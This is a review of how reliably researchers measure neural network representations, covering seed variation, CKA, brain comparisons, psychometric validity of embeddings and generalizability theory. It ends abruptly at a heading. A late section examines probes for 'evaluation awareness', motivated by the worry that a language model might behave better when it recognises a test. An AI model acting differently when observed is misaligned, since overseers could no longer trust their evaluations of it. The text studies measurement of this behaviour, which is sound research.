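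Very large networks trained from different seeds can show a similar pattern of similarity between layers even when their representations differ. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used linear CKA to compare the layers of very wide or deep image networks. They found long runs of layers with nearly identical representations, which they called block structure. The block appeared in every training run with varying size and position, but the representations inside it were unique to each network. A single direction holds most of the variance in these layers, so linear CKA mainly compares that direction, which differs between networks. Linear CKA matched layers across seeds almost perfectly in Kornblith and colleagues' small classifier, but that result may not extend to networks like these.

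### Retraining language models

Retraining language models is expensive, so collections of retrained copies are rare and the models in them are small. An early collection, MultiBERTs (2022), contains 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds, but includes snapshots taken during training for only five of them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its seeds change both the initial weights and how documents are combined into training batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

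van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, at many points during training. Probe scores improved at about the same stage in every run, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and they followed similar paths across seeds. The researchers conclude that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. But they calculated each of their measures within a single run: the probe's score, its description length, and the angle between probes from successive snapshots. Two copies could match on all three and still arrange the information differently, because each copy has its own probes. The results show that probes can extract about as much from one copy as from another, which is a weaker conclusion.

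The copies' answers differed more than their accuracy did. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two copies would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

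Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in their training loss. A study that used a model from one of these runs could misrepresent the design. Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small and poorly made tests more than real differences in bias. Testing the same models on new questions could separate the two explanations, which retraining can't do.

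### Seeds in comparisons with brains

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words. Prediction models learned to predict the next word, and feedback models learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. They trained ten copies of each, which differed only in their initial weights. The correlation between two copies' tables of distances averaged 0.71 in both layers of the prediction models, and 0.76 and 0.78 in the two layers of the feedback models. Squaring these correlations, as in Mehrer and colleagues' measure, gives 50–60% shared variance.

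Yang and colleagues then compared every copy with brain scans of 102 adults who were learning the language, and mapped where in the brain the distances matched. Maps from any two prediction models had an average correlation of 0.87 for the first layer and 0.86 for the second, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for the feedback models. All ten prediction models had statistically significant matches somewhere in the brain, as did four of the ten feedback models.

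The feedback models therefore had slightly more consistent representations but far less consistent brain maps. This is probably because they match the brain only weakly, so their maps contain little real variation from place to place and small differences between copies can dominate. In the main analysis, which used one feedback model, the match was stronger in the second layer, but when Yang and colleagues averaged the distance tables of ten copies, only the first layer had a significant match.

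Averaging over copies makes a result less dependent on any one of them. To estimate the reliability of an averaged map, Yang and colleagues use a split-half method: they divide the ten copies into two groups of five, correlate the groups' average maps, and adjust the result because each half has only five copies. The adjustment is a case of the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of k runs from the correlation r between single runs:

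reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the pairwise correlations above, the formula gives about 0.98 for the average of ten prediction maps and 0.56 to 0.60 for the average of ten feedback maps. These figures reflect only variation between seeds. Every map uses the same brain scans, so any error in the scans affects all the maps, and maps based on new participants could agree less well.

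Neuroscientists usually allow for noise in brain recordings by calculating a noise ceiling, the highest similarity that any model could reach given that noise. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, argue that the ceiling should also include the variation between copies of the model. They call their version integrated reliability:

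integrated reliability = √(model reliability × brain reliability)

Model reliability is the correlation between matched dimensions in copies of a model trained from different seeds. If it is 0.49 and the reliability of the brain data is 0.64, the ceiling on the measured similarity between model and brain is 0.56, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If every copy of the model were identical, the ceiling would be 0.80. An observed similarity of 0.50 is 89% of the first ceiling and 63% of the second.

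If the observed similarity is well below integrated reliability, the model and the brain must differ in ways that noise can't explain. If it reaches integrated reliability, the model may already be right, and finding out would take more reliable models and recordings. Chen and Bonner confirmed this in simulations where they knew the true similarity. They also compared copies of an image network with scans of the visual cortex. Similarity to the brain fell rapidly from the high-variance dimensions to the weaker ones. Many of the weaker dimensions were reliable in both the network and the scans, so the mismatch there seems to be real.

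The lower ceiling, 0.56, is appropriate for a claim about a network design, because a newly trained copy would have somewhat different representations. It is too lenient for a claim about one particular trained network. That network gives the same activations every time, so its reliability is 1 and the ceiling is 0.80. Using 0.56 would attribute part of a real mismatch to noise.

### From one set of images to another

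Researchers can also test consistency by keeping the networks fixed and changing the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, including everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each collection with the same model pairs' scores from every other collection. The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

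Pairs of models that look relatively similar on one collection of images tend to look relatively similar on others. Their similarity scores are less stable than their ranking, particularly for moderately similar pairs. The correlation between two collections' scores doesn't show this instability, because it would stay the same if every score in one collection were halved. But the rankings from aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images agreed little with those from almost any other collection, so a ranking based on everyday photographs poorly predicts how similarly two models represent medical scans.

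Consistency depended more on the training objective than on the models' architecture or size. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. It was lowest when one model in the pair had learned to match images with text and the other to classify labelled images. The objective was partly confounded with the training data, because only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with six models, one for each combination of the three objectives and two architectures, and found much the same pattern.

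One possible explanation is that self-supervised models learn features that don't depend on a particular set of categories. Another, which Ciernik and colleagues also raise, is that these models were trained on very different tasks, from solving jigsaw puzzles made of image patches to filling in missing parts of an image. If these differences give the pairs of models a wide range of similarity scores, the correlation between collections will be higher even if each score is no more stable. For the same reason, a probe looks more reliable when the networks it measures differ more.

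The relation between representational similarity and performance also varied across image datasets. On datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, models with similar representations usually had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

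They also tested how many images are needed for a stable score, using ImageNet subsets with between 1 and 40 images from each of its 1,000 categories. Linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, roughly ten times as many as in the original Platonic comparison. A local version of CKA, which responds mainly to short distances, needed 30,000. Scores from 500 random subsets of these sizes varied little for linear CKA and slightly more for the local version. However, agreement between subsets of the same size doesn't rule out sampling bias, because they would all share it.

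### Stable scores from a shortcut

If every run can use the same shortcut, retraining will produce the same misleading score. In the sentences Lu and colleagues used, a probe could identify the right person from the verb, since "promised" always points to the first person named and "told" to the second. To test for this, they removed all the sentences with a given verb from the probe's training data and then tested the probe on those sentences.

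When the training data contained no other sentences with the same verb, the best probes on the six smaller models lost at least 30 percentage points of accuracy on sentences of the "promised" type. One of these models was Llama-3.2-1B Base, whose overall score had varied by only one sentence across the three seeds. Its best probe had classified more than 90% of the "promised" sentences correctly when the training data included the verb. On Qwen3-14B, the accuracy of a probe that used the activations for the second person and the verb fell only from 95.8% to 94.4%.

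The test may exaggerate how much the smaller models' probes relied on the verb. All eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb, so removing it leaves the probe with only what it learned from the other two languages and from "told" sentences. Some of the drop could therefore come from poor transfer between languages. Training the probes with more seeds would not have raised either question, because the verb was equally available to every probe.

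## Psychometric studies of embeddings and representation distances

Retraining a network with a different seed shows whether a score stays similar. Psychologists have statistics for measuring stability under other changes, such as a new rater or a different set of questions, but they developed them for people taking tests. To apply these statistics to neural networks, researchers first have to decide what takes the place of the person. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) call this the translation step and point out several candidates.

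Four studies made the translation in different ways:

| Subject | Person | Item | Rater | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias scores | Pair of gendered words | Word such as "poetry" | Scoring rule | Training seed |
| Embeddings of survey questions | Survey question | Dimension of the embedding | Embedding model | None |
| Distances between fine-tuned networks | Layer, or group of training runs | Test input | Distance formula | Random half of the test inputs |
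| Explanations of concepts | Concept found in a network | Batch of text | Formula or human judge | Repeated calculation |

The choice of "person" determines what a good result means, because reliability coefficients and correlations both depend on differences between persons. For example, a correlation calculated over layers shows whether two measures order the layers similarly, but it may show nothing about whether they would order networks similarly.

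### Gender bias in word embeddings

Du and colleagues used 23 gender pairs, such as father and mother, and three scoring rules. The simplest rule subtracts one cosine similarity from another:

score = cos(poetry, father) − cos(poetry, mother)

The second rule measures how far the embedding of "poetry" lies along the direction from "mother" to "father". The third takes the 100 nearest neighbours of "poetry", uses the first rule to decide whether each leans male or female, and subtracts the female share from the male share.

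To measure consistency across the 32 seeds, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC). For a given word and rule, the scores form a table with a row for each gender pair and a column for each seed. The variance in the table then has three parts:

ICC across seeds = pair variance / (pair variance + seed variance + leftover variance)

Suppose three gender pairs score 1, 2 and 3 with one seed and 2, 3 and 4 with another. The ordinary correlation between the seeds is 1, but the ICC is 0.67 because the second seed raises every score by 1. That shift counts as error because researchers normally use one arbitrary seed.

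To measure agreement between scoring rules, Du and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that omits the column variance. A constant shift between two rules' scores therefore does not lower the ICC, but a difference in spread does. For example, if one rule gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is only 0.20.

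Most words and gender pairs had an ICC above 0.6 across seeds, whichever rule was used. Rare words were less consistent. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, only 0.1% of words in the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.50, but this was ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

Across scoring rules, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was low for most words and gender pairs, even though the correlations between the rules' scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Both results are possible because those correlations compare different words, while a word's ICC compares gender pairs. For example, "poetry" can lean female and "algebra" male under every rule, while the gender pairs that show this most strongly differ from rule to rule. The ICC would also be lower if some rules produced more widely spread scores than others, unless the researcher first put the scores on a common scale.

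The third statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures whether the items in a test vary together. With t items,

alpha = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total score)

For example, suppose "poetry" scores 1, 2 and 3 with three gender pairs, and "dance" scores 1, 3 and 2. Each word's scores have a variance of 1. The totals for the three pairs are 2, 5 and 5, which have a variance of 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.67. If "dance" had also scored 1, 2 and 3, the totals would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 1.

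Du and colleagues calculated alpha for six concepts, each represented by eight words, and most values were at least 0.70, the usual minimum. This minimum is fairly easy to reach because alpha rises with the number of items. Eight equally variable words reach it with an average correlation of only 0.23, and for the 23 gender pairs, which Du and colleagues also treated as items, 0.09 is enough. Alpha also depended on the training text. For the mathematics words, it was high in embeddings trained on a science forum but low and erratic in those trained on a history forum.

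Scores are consistent across seeds but agree poorly between rules, so retraining the embeddings will probably produce similar scores, while switching rules may not. Averaging over more seeds would not resolve the disagreement between rules. Du and colleagues classify agreement between rules as a form of reliability, but by Campbell and Fiske's definition it is closer to convergent validity, because the rules are different methods. However, the third rule is not fully independent of the first, because it uses the first rule's scores.

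These coefficients don't measure whether a bias score can distinguish a more biased set of embeddings from a less biased one, which researchers need to know when they test a method for removing bias. Measuring that would require many sets of embeddings with different amounts of bias, each treated like a person taking a test. Du and colleagues did not test whether the scores are valid, and problems with a similar measure give reason to doubt it. Van der Wal and colleagues discuss the Word Embedding Association Test, a widely used measure that also compares similarities between words. It sometimes gives contradictory results for word lists with similar meanings, and it does not seem to predict bias in the systems that use the embeddings.

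### Embeddings of survey questions

Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, studied validity. They treated a survey question's embedding as a measure of a construct, a person's understanding of the question. They wrote 5,436 questions by combining 117 specific concepts, such as the state of health services, with 19 templates. This gave them sets of questions that differed only in concept or only in wording.

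Psychologists can check a test's content validity by reading its items. Because the dimensions of an embedding cannot be read this way, Fang and colleagues trained linear probes to recover four properties of a question from its embedding: its length, its form (such as a direct question or a request to agree), its specific concept, and its general type (such as a question about feelings or about rights). As a control, they ran the same probes on random embeddings, which still reveal which words a question contains. When probing for properties other than length, they used training and test questions of different lengths so that a probe could not succeed by detecting length.

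At first, probes for the specific concept scored perfectly even on random embeddings, because a word like "health" reveals the concept. Fang and colleagues then made the task harder. For instance, a probe trained on questions about the importance of achievement had to recognise questions about the importance of success as the matching concept.

They tested convergent and discriminant validity together by comparing cosine similarities. A question about health services should be closer to the same question about medical services than to the same question about religious services. In a second version of the test, it should be closer to a reworded question about health services than to an otherwise identical question about religious services.

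The test of predictive validity used the answers of 2,204 people in the United Kingdom to 94 questions from the European Social Survey. A model received each person's background and the embedding of a question it had not seen, and predicted the person's answer. The table gives the main results for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Embedding | Concept probe | Form probe | Similar concept closer than dissimilar | Correlation with real answers |
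|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,024 dimensions | 54.8% | 73.1% | Failed | 0.338 |
| fastText | 71.1% | 65.6% | Failed | 0.356 |
| GloVe | 90.8% | 64.2% | Failed | 0.347 |
| BERT-base | 81.5% | 94.4% | Failed | 0.411 |
| Sentence-BERT (DistilRoBERTa) | 91.6% | 77.6% | 98.3% of cases | 0.374 |
| Sentence-BERT (MPNet) | 92.9% | 80.5% | 96.8% of cases | 0.406 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 90.3% | 85.3% | 95.4% of cases | 0.386 |

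Fang and colleagues conclude that the last three, all designed to represent whole sentences, are the most valid overall. No embedding revealed the general type of question better than the random ones did.

Different kinds of evidence about an embedding's validity often conflict. A probe could match concepts from GloVe embeddings 90.8% of the time, but GloVe failed the similarity test. BERT-base also failed that test, yet gave the best predictions of people's answers. One likely reason is that a probe or random forest can learn which dimensions matter, while cosine similarity uses all of them. Fang and colleagues also suggest that cosine similarity may be unsuitable for BERT. An embedding can therefore be valid as input to a trained predictor even if the distances computed from it are not valid.

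The evidence for predictive validity is weaker than the correlations alone indicate. Using each person's average answer to other questions as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.187, and BERT-base raised this to 0.411. But random embeddings reached 0.338, so only about a third of the improvement depended on more than word identity. With lasso regression, a linear method, most of the embeddings predicted no better than the person's average.

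Passing the second version of the similarity test alone is weak evidence that an embedding captures meaning, because a simple word count that gives less weight to common words passed it in 94.5% of cases. The word count probably passed because changing "health" to "religious" replaces a rare word, whereas rewording a question mostly changes common ones. It did not pass the first version, where both comparison questions replace the same word.

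### Distances between fine-tuned networks

Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, applied similar tests to the similarity measures themselves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network on a specific task, and its results can vary greatly with the random seed when the task has little data. Researchers usually report this instability as the standard deviation of accuracy, but Du and Nguyen point out that the standard deviation can be 0 even when the networks disagree on every input.

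They therefore also measured instability in the representations. They fine-tuned large versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 20 seeds on each of three small language tasks. For each layer, they averaged the distances between all 190 pairs of networks, using SVCCA, Procrustes distance and linear CKA. They converted similarities to distances by subtracting them from 1.

For BERT, the three measures correlated above 0.77 with one another across layers. Du and Nguyen considered this good convergent validity, but noted that none of the three was an established standard.

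Du and Nguyen then ran a known-groups test, which checks whether a measure separates groups that ought to differ. Some fine-tuning runs fail, with accuracy no better than always guessing the most common label. Other researchers had found that the training signal nearly vanishes in such runs, so the weights change little. Since all runs start from the same pretrained weights, failed runs should stay more alike than successful ones. Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate to produce more failures and got 9 to 13 failed runs out of 20 in each group.

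As expected, CKA and Procrustes distance both showed less instability among the failed runs than among the successful ones. SVCCA did not separate the two groups in the bottom layers, even though it had agreed with the other two measures, so that agreement did not guarantee its validity.

This is possible because the correlations are computed across layers, which take the place of persons, while the known-groups test compares groups of runs. Suppose measure A gives three successive layers distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in both failed and successful runs. Measure B gives the same values in failed runs but 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in successful ones. The two measures correlate perfectly within each group, but only B separates the groups. If instability tends to rise with depth, measures that follow this trend will correlate highly with each other. The three measures also share a method, in Campbell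 and Fiske's sense, because they all use the same activations.

Du and Nguyen suggest that SVCCA may overlook small differences, since fine-tuning changes the bottom layers least. The small test sets may also have contributed. One task had 139 test inputs, while each layer of the large BERT has 1,024 units. Having fewer inputs than units is a known problem for CCA and may affect SVCCA too.

The failure is not conclusive evidence against SVCCA because, as Du and Nguyen acknowledge, the expected answer came from observations of failed runs and not from an established theory. However, the convergent evidence for SVCCA also weakened on a sentiment task with about eight times as much training data as the largest of the other three tasks. There, SVCCA's correlations for BERT fell to −0.24 with CKA and 0.14 with Procrustes distance, while CKA and Procrustes distance still correlated at 0.78.

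Du and Nguyen also recalculated the scores on random halves of the test inputs. The results barely changed for any measure, including SVCCA. Du and Nguyen count this stability as evidence of validity, but it is closer to evidence of reliability.

Du and Nguyen also compared ordinary fine-tuning with four methods for making it more stable. CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the five in nearly the same order for every model and task, but the standard deviation of performance sometimes gave a different order. For BERT on a paraphrase task, a method called Mixout was the most stable by standard deviation but second to last by disagreement between the networks' individual answers. The measures agreed more when the networks were less stable, probably because large differences show up in every measure. Du and Nguyen recommend using at least one measure of predictions and one of representations,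 especially when a single measure indicates that the networks are stable.

### How to read a multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, to separate agreement about a construct from agreement due to a shared method. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin et al., 2024) reports such a table for measures used to interpret language models. Each concept in the study is a unit or direction in a network's activations that may correspond to a recognisable pattern, such as words for compass points. The main analysis used 200 concepts from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were individual neurons and half came from a sparse autoencoder.

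The first trait is faithfulness, or how much the network's output changes when the researcher removes a concept from the activations or strengthens it slightly. The second is readability, or how easily a person can understand the concept. Li and colleagues estimate readability from the similarity in meaning among the words most strongly linked to a concept. They treat readability as two traits, one for the input words that activate the concept and one for the output words the concept makes more likely.

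Before building the table, they dropped four measures with reliability below 0.9. One was a score from GPT-4, which writes a description of the concept and uses it to predict the concept's activations. This score varied too much between repeated calculations. The other three were inconsistent across ten batches of text. Two of these score readability by how often words occur together, which works badly for compass points because a passage often mentions only one direction. A measure based on word embeddings ranked compass points first out of 200 concepts, whereas one based on co-occurrence ranked them 172nd.

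In simplified form, the results for the remaining measures are:

| | Faithfulness, formula 1 | Faithfulness, formula 2 | Input readability | Output readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, formula 1 | at least 0.9 | | | |
| Faithfulness, formula 2 | about 0.5 | at least 0.9 | | |
| Input readability | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0–0.3 | at least 0.9 | |
| Output readability | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0–0.3 | below 0.15 | at least 0.9 |

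The diagonal holds each measure's reliability, here Cronbach's alpha with the ten batches as items. If these values are low, the rest of the table is not very informative. Correlations between different measures of the same trait, such as the 0.5 between the two faithfulness formulas, should be high if the measures have convergent validity. Correlations between measures of different traits should be clearly lower, as they are here, which is evidence of discriminant validity.

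The 0.5 is better than it looks next to the 0.9 because the off-diagonal correlations are Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Pearson's. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71.

The table should also show how much of the agreement comes from shared methods. Some of it did for faithfulness measures, which agreed more when they used the same way of altering activations or of measuring the change in output.

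A complete multitrait-multimethod design would measure every trait by every method. Li and colleagues could not do this for faithfulness and readability, since faithfulness is measured by altering activations and readability by word meanings. The low correlations between them could therefore come from the difference in method as well as in trait. Input and output readability provide better discriminant evidence, because their correlation stayed below 0.15 even though both are measured with the same embedding-based formulas, which should raise it.

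As a further check, three people scored each concept from 1 to 5. Their scores agreed well, with a tau of 0.73 to 0.79 between pairs of raters. The best automatic measure of input readability had a tau of 0.56 with the human scores. The GPT-4 score, which Li and colleagues had rejected as unreliable, had a tau of 0.54, so a fixed reliability cut-off of 0.9 can exclude a useful measure. Averaging repeated GPT-4 scores would probably make them more reliable and might raise that correlation, but a single score cost about a dollar per concept.

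### Validity checks for embedding-based social measures

Social scientists also use distances between text embeddings to measure constructs such as novelty, creativity and political bias. *The Proxy Presumption*, published in May 2026, argues that because embeddings are trained without labels, there is no reason to expect these distances to isolate the construct. Suppose one part of an embedding encodes a text's stance and another part encodes its topic. Two texts take opposite stances, represented by opposite vectors of length 1, and share a topic, represented by identical vectors of length 3. Their cosine similarity is (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.80, so they score as very similar despite their opposite stances.

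The paper proposes a Construct Validity Protocol, which includes reporting evidence on five "Validity Cards":

1. Stability: the ICC when researchers change details such as the embedding model or the way they combine word embeddings.
2. Convergent validity: the correlation with an independent measure, such as expert ratings.
3. Discriminant and incremental validity: how well topic, length and style alone predict the score, and whether the score improves predictions of human labels beyond what those features provide.
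4. Known groups (optional): whether the score separates texts that clearly have the property from texts that clearly lack it.
5. Criterion validity: whether the score predicts outcomes in the real world.

It also suggests a way to reduce the influence of topic and style. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct but keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's.

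The paper demonstrates the first and third cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. Across 2,000 comments, eight versions of the score had an ICC of 0.85, and their average had an ICC of 0.98. But topic, length and style together predicted 78% of the variance in the score, and topic accounted for nearly all of this. Adding the score to these features raised the AUC for predicting human labels only from 0.966 to 0.983.

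The 78% in this example is weaker evidence against the score than it appears. The "topic" features come from word counts, so they can detect words such as "thanks", which are a large part of how people express gratitude. As with controls for probes, the researcher first has to decide whether recognising a word counts as part of the construct.

*The Proxy Presumption* also reviews 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social constructs in text. Eleven reported rigorous evidence of reliability, but only one reported rigorous evidence of convergent validity, one of predictive validity and none of discriminant validity. The reliability evidence was mostly agreement between the people who labelled the texts, rather than stability of the computed score. The reliability of the review itself is uncertain because it leaves independent double coding to future work.

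*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) provides several of these kinds of evidence for scores of depression, anxiety and worry. The scores are projections of embeddings of people's written answers onto directions chosen from theory. No translation step is needed because the persons are actual people. The scores for depression and anxiety correlated with established clinical questionnaires, and their split-half reliability depended on the format of the written answers. Because depression and anxiety often occur together, a correlation with a depression questionnaire does not by itself show that a score measures depression rather than anxiety or general distress.

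## How much measurement error there is and how it can be corrected

Du and colleagues calculated separate coefficients for training seeds and scoring rules. These coefficients don't show how much error each choice adds to a single score, or how many seeds and rules a researcher should average over. Estimating these requires analyzing all the choices together.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests, divides the variance in scores between the objects of measurement, such as networks, and the facets of the procedure. A facet is a choice that another careful researcher might have made differently, such as the wording of a prompt. A researcher measures every network under every combination of choices, then estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each interaction.

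If a second prompt raises every network's score by 0.05, the networks' ranking stays the same. But suppose network A scores 0.20 with prompt 1 and 0.30 with prompt 2, while network B scores 0.30 and 0.20. Both networks average 0.25, and so do both prompts, so all the variance is in the interaction between network and prompt. Which network scores higher then depends on the prompt used.

The generalizability coefficient for rankings therefore counts only interactions and leftover variance as error:

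coefficient = object variance / (object variance + interaction and leftover variance)

Averaging over several prompts divides the network-by-prompt interaction variance by the number of prompts. For claims about absolute levels, a stricter coefficient also includes shifts such as the 0.05 in the error.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. The requests are the objects, and the language models are a facet. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the coefficient for a single grade is only 0.74, because the ranking of the requests changes somewhat with the model and prompt. Averaging five such runs raises the coefficient to 0.78, while averaging four grades, from two prompts with each of two models,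 raises it to 0.88.

### One probe score under 36 framings

A language model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore built probes to detect whether a model registers that it is in a test. The usual method takes the average activations for prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. The researcher then scores how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds:

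score = largest value of |AUC − 0.5| in any layer

A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 0.5 is perfect separation.

Two studies used AUCs of this kind to examine whether larger models recognise tests better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the AUC rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no consistent rise in 11 other models. In the Gemma 2 family, the best layer's AUC fell from 0.756 with 2 billion parameters to 0.586 with 27 billion.

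Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tests how much the score depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair surround the same task text, so only the framing can influence the direction. Noël built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models and scored it on the 400 prompts that both earlier studies used.

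The table gives the scores for one test framing combined with three framings of ordinary use. In the test framing, the model is told that human supervisors are watching the session. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
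| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first framing would conclude that larger models recognise tests better, while one who used the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

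With only four models, this range is weak evidence on its own. If the scores were random numbers from a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts into random halves and calculated each pair's trend with size in both. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after adjusting for each half having fewer prompts than the full set. Most of the differences between framings are therefore not due to the particular scoring prompts Noël used, though they could still be specific to these four models.

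The directions also depended on the framing. In ten models from four families, two directions built from the same pair of framings with different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37. Truth probes show a similar dependence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found mostly low cosine similarity between directions built from statements alone and directions built from prompts that also asked whether the statement was correct.

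### Why more prompts help and more items do not

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores. The generalizability coefficient for a study that uses one pair of framings and one sample of items was 0.018. For k pairs of framings and n blocks of scoring items, the coefficient is

coefficient = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the model-by-framing interaction, I is the variance from the model-by-item interaction, and R is the remaining variance. F was 13.4 times as large as I. The published results imply that F was about 46 times as large as M, and I about 3.4 times as large as M.

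Adding items shrinks I and R but leaves F unchanged. Even with unlimited items, the coefficient for one pair of framings is only 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, it would be 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. A Kendall's W of 0.066 supports the diagnosis, since W is 1 if every framing ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

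The conventional standard of 0.80 requires the error terms to total at most a quarter of M. On these estimates, meeting it would take more than 180 pairs of framings, even with unlimited items. Noël recommends about nine, generously assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores do. The published scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all the framings span 0.023. Each published score comes from one set of prompts, so some of the spread among the scores is probably the same interaction that the extra framings are meant to average out.

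The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent prompts, because each framing appears in six of them. The full design's coefficient drops from 0.629 to 0.257 when the analysis accounts for this overlap by treating the two kinds of framing as separate facets. By this analysis, reaching 0.80 would require 56 test framings.

Besides the choice of prompts, descriptions of the method often omit which layers count towards the maximum, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to cut long prompts short, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. In an analysis that included version as a facet, the version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, the line-ending convention alone reversed the sign of a main result.

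If everyone agreed on one version, the differences between versions would no longer count as error. In this analysis, the coefficient was 0.526 for conclusions about a single fixed version and 0.041 for conclusions that should hold across versions. The 27.5% depends on the 12 versions Noël chose to write, so it reflects how much freedom the descriptions leave rather than how much real studies differ.

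### Scores from directions with no information about testing

A direction could also score well by detecting a prompt's format rather than by recognising tests. Among the 400 scoring prompts, the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the rest are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" and "write". This doesn't show that counting words works better than probing, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of these prompts and the probe did not.

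Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The published directions are averages of the differences between paired prompts. For the control, Noël randomly reversed the signs of the differences before averaging, which removed the information about which prompt in each pair concerned testing. Across four models and two prompt formats, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores.

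Control directions can score this well partly because the two kinds of scoring prompt differ along many directions, so even an arbitrary direction separates them to some extent. The method also takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign of the separation. The published score for the largest of the four models, 0.190, was below the average control score in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). One model beat its controls by at least two standard deviations with one format, and two other models did with the other, but none did with both.

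Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different control. Their probes had an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer of each of six models, and they report that random directions did not explain this. But random directions, unlike sign-reversed ones, can't retain any format or style that the probe's prompts share. They also built every probe from the same 16 pairs of prompts, so we can't tell from their results how much the scores depend on the choice of prompts.

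Averaging over more prompts does not remove an error that all the prompts share. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every language model favour longer requests. The method counted this bias as real variance between requests, which raised the generalizability coefficient. Noël found a comparable problem after re-expressing each score relative to its controls, which raised the coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484 in seven models. Two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average, so the scores had partly become a more reliable measure of how far a direction fell short of an arbitrary one.

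*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that equally accurate probes can differ greatly in such errors. Klein trained probes to detect opinions of a restaurant's service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. Among the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only a review's opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one language model, and by 25% to 63% in another. The effect was smaller when Klein trained the probes on reviews where the two opinions were unrelated.

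### Which published claims survive

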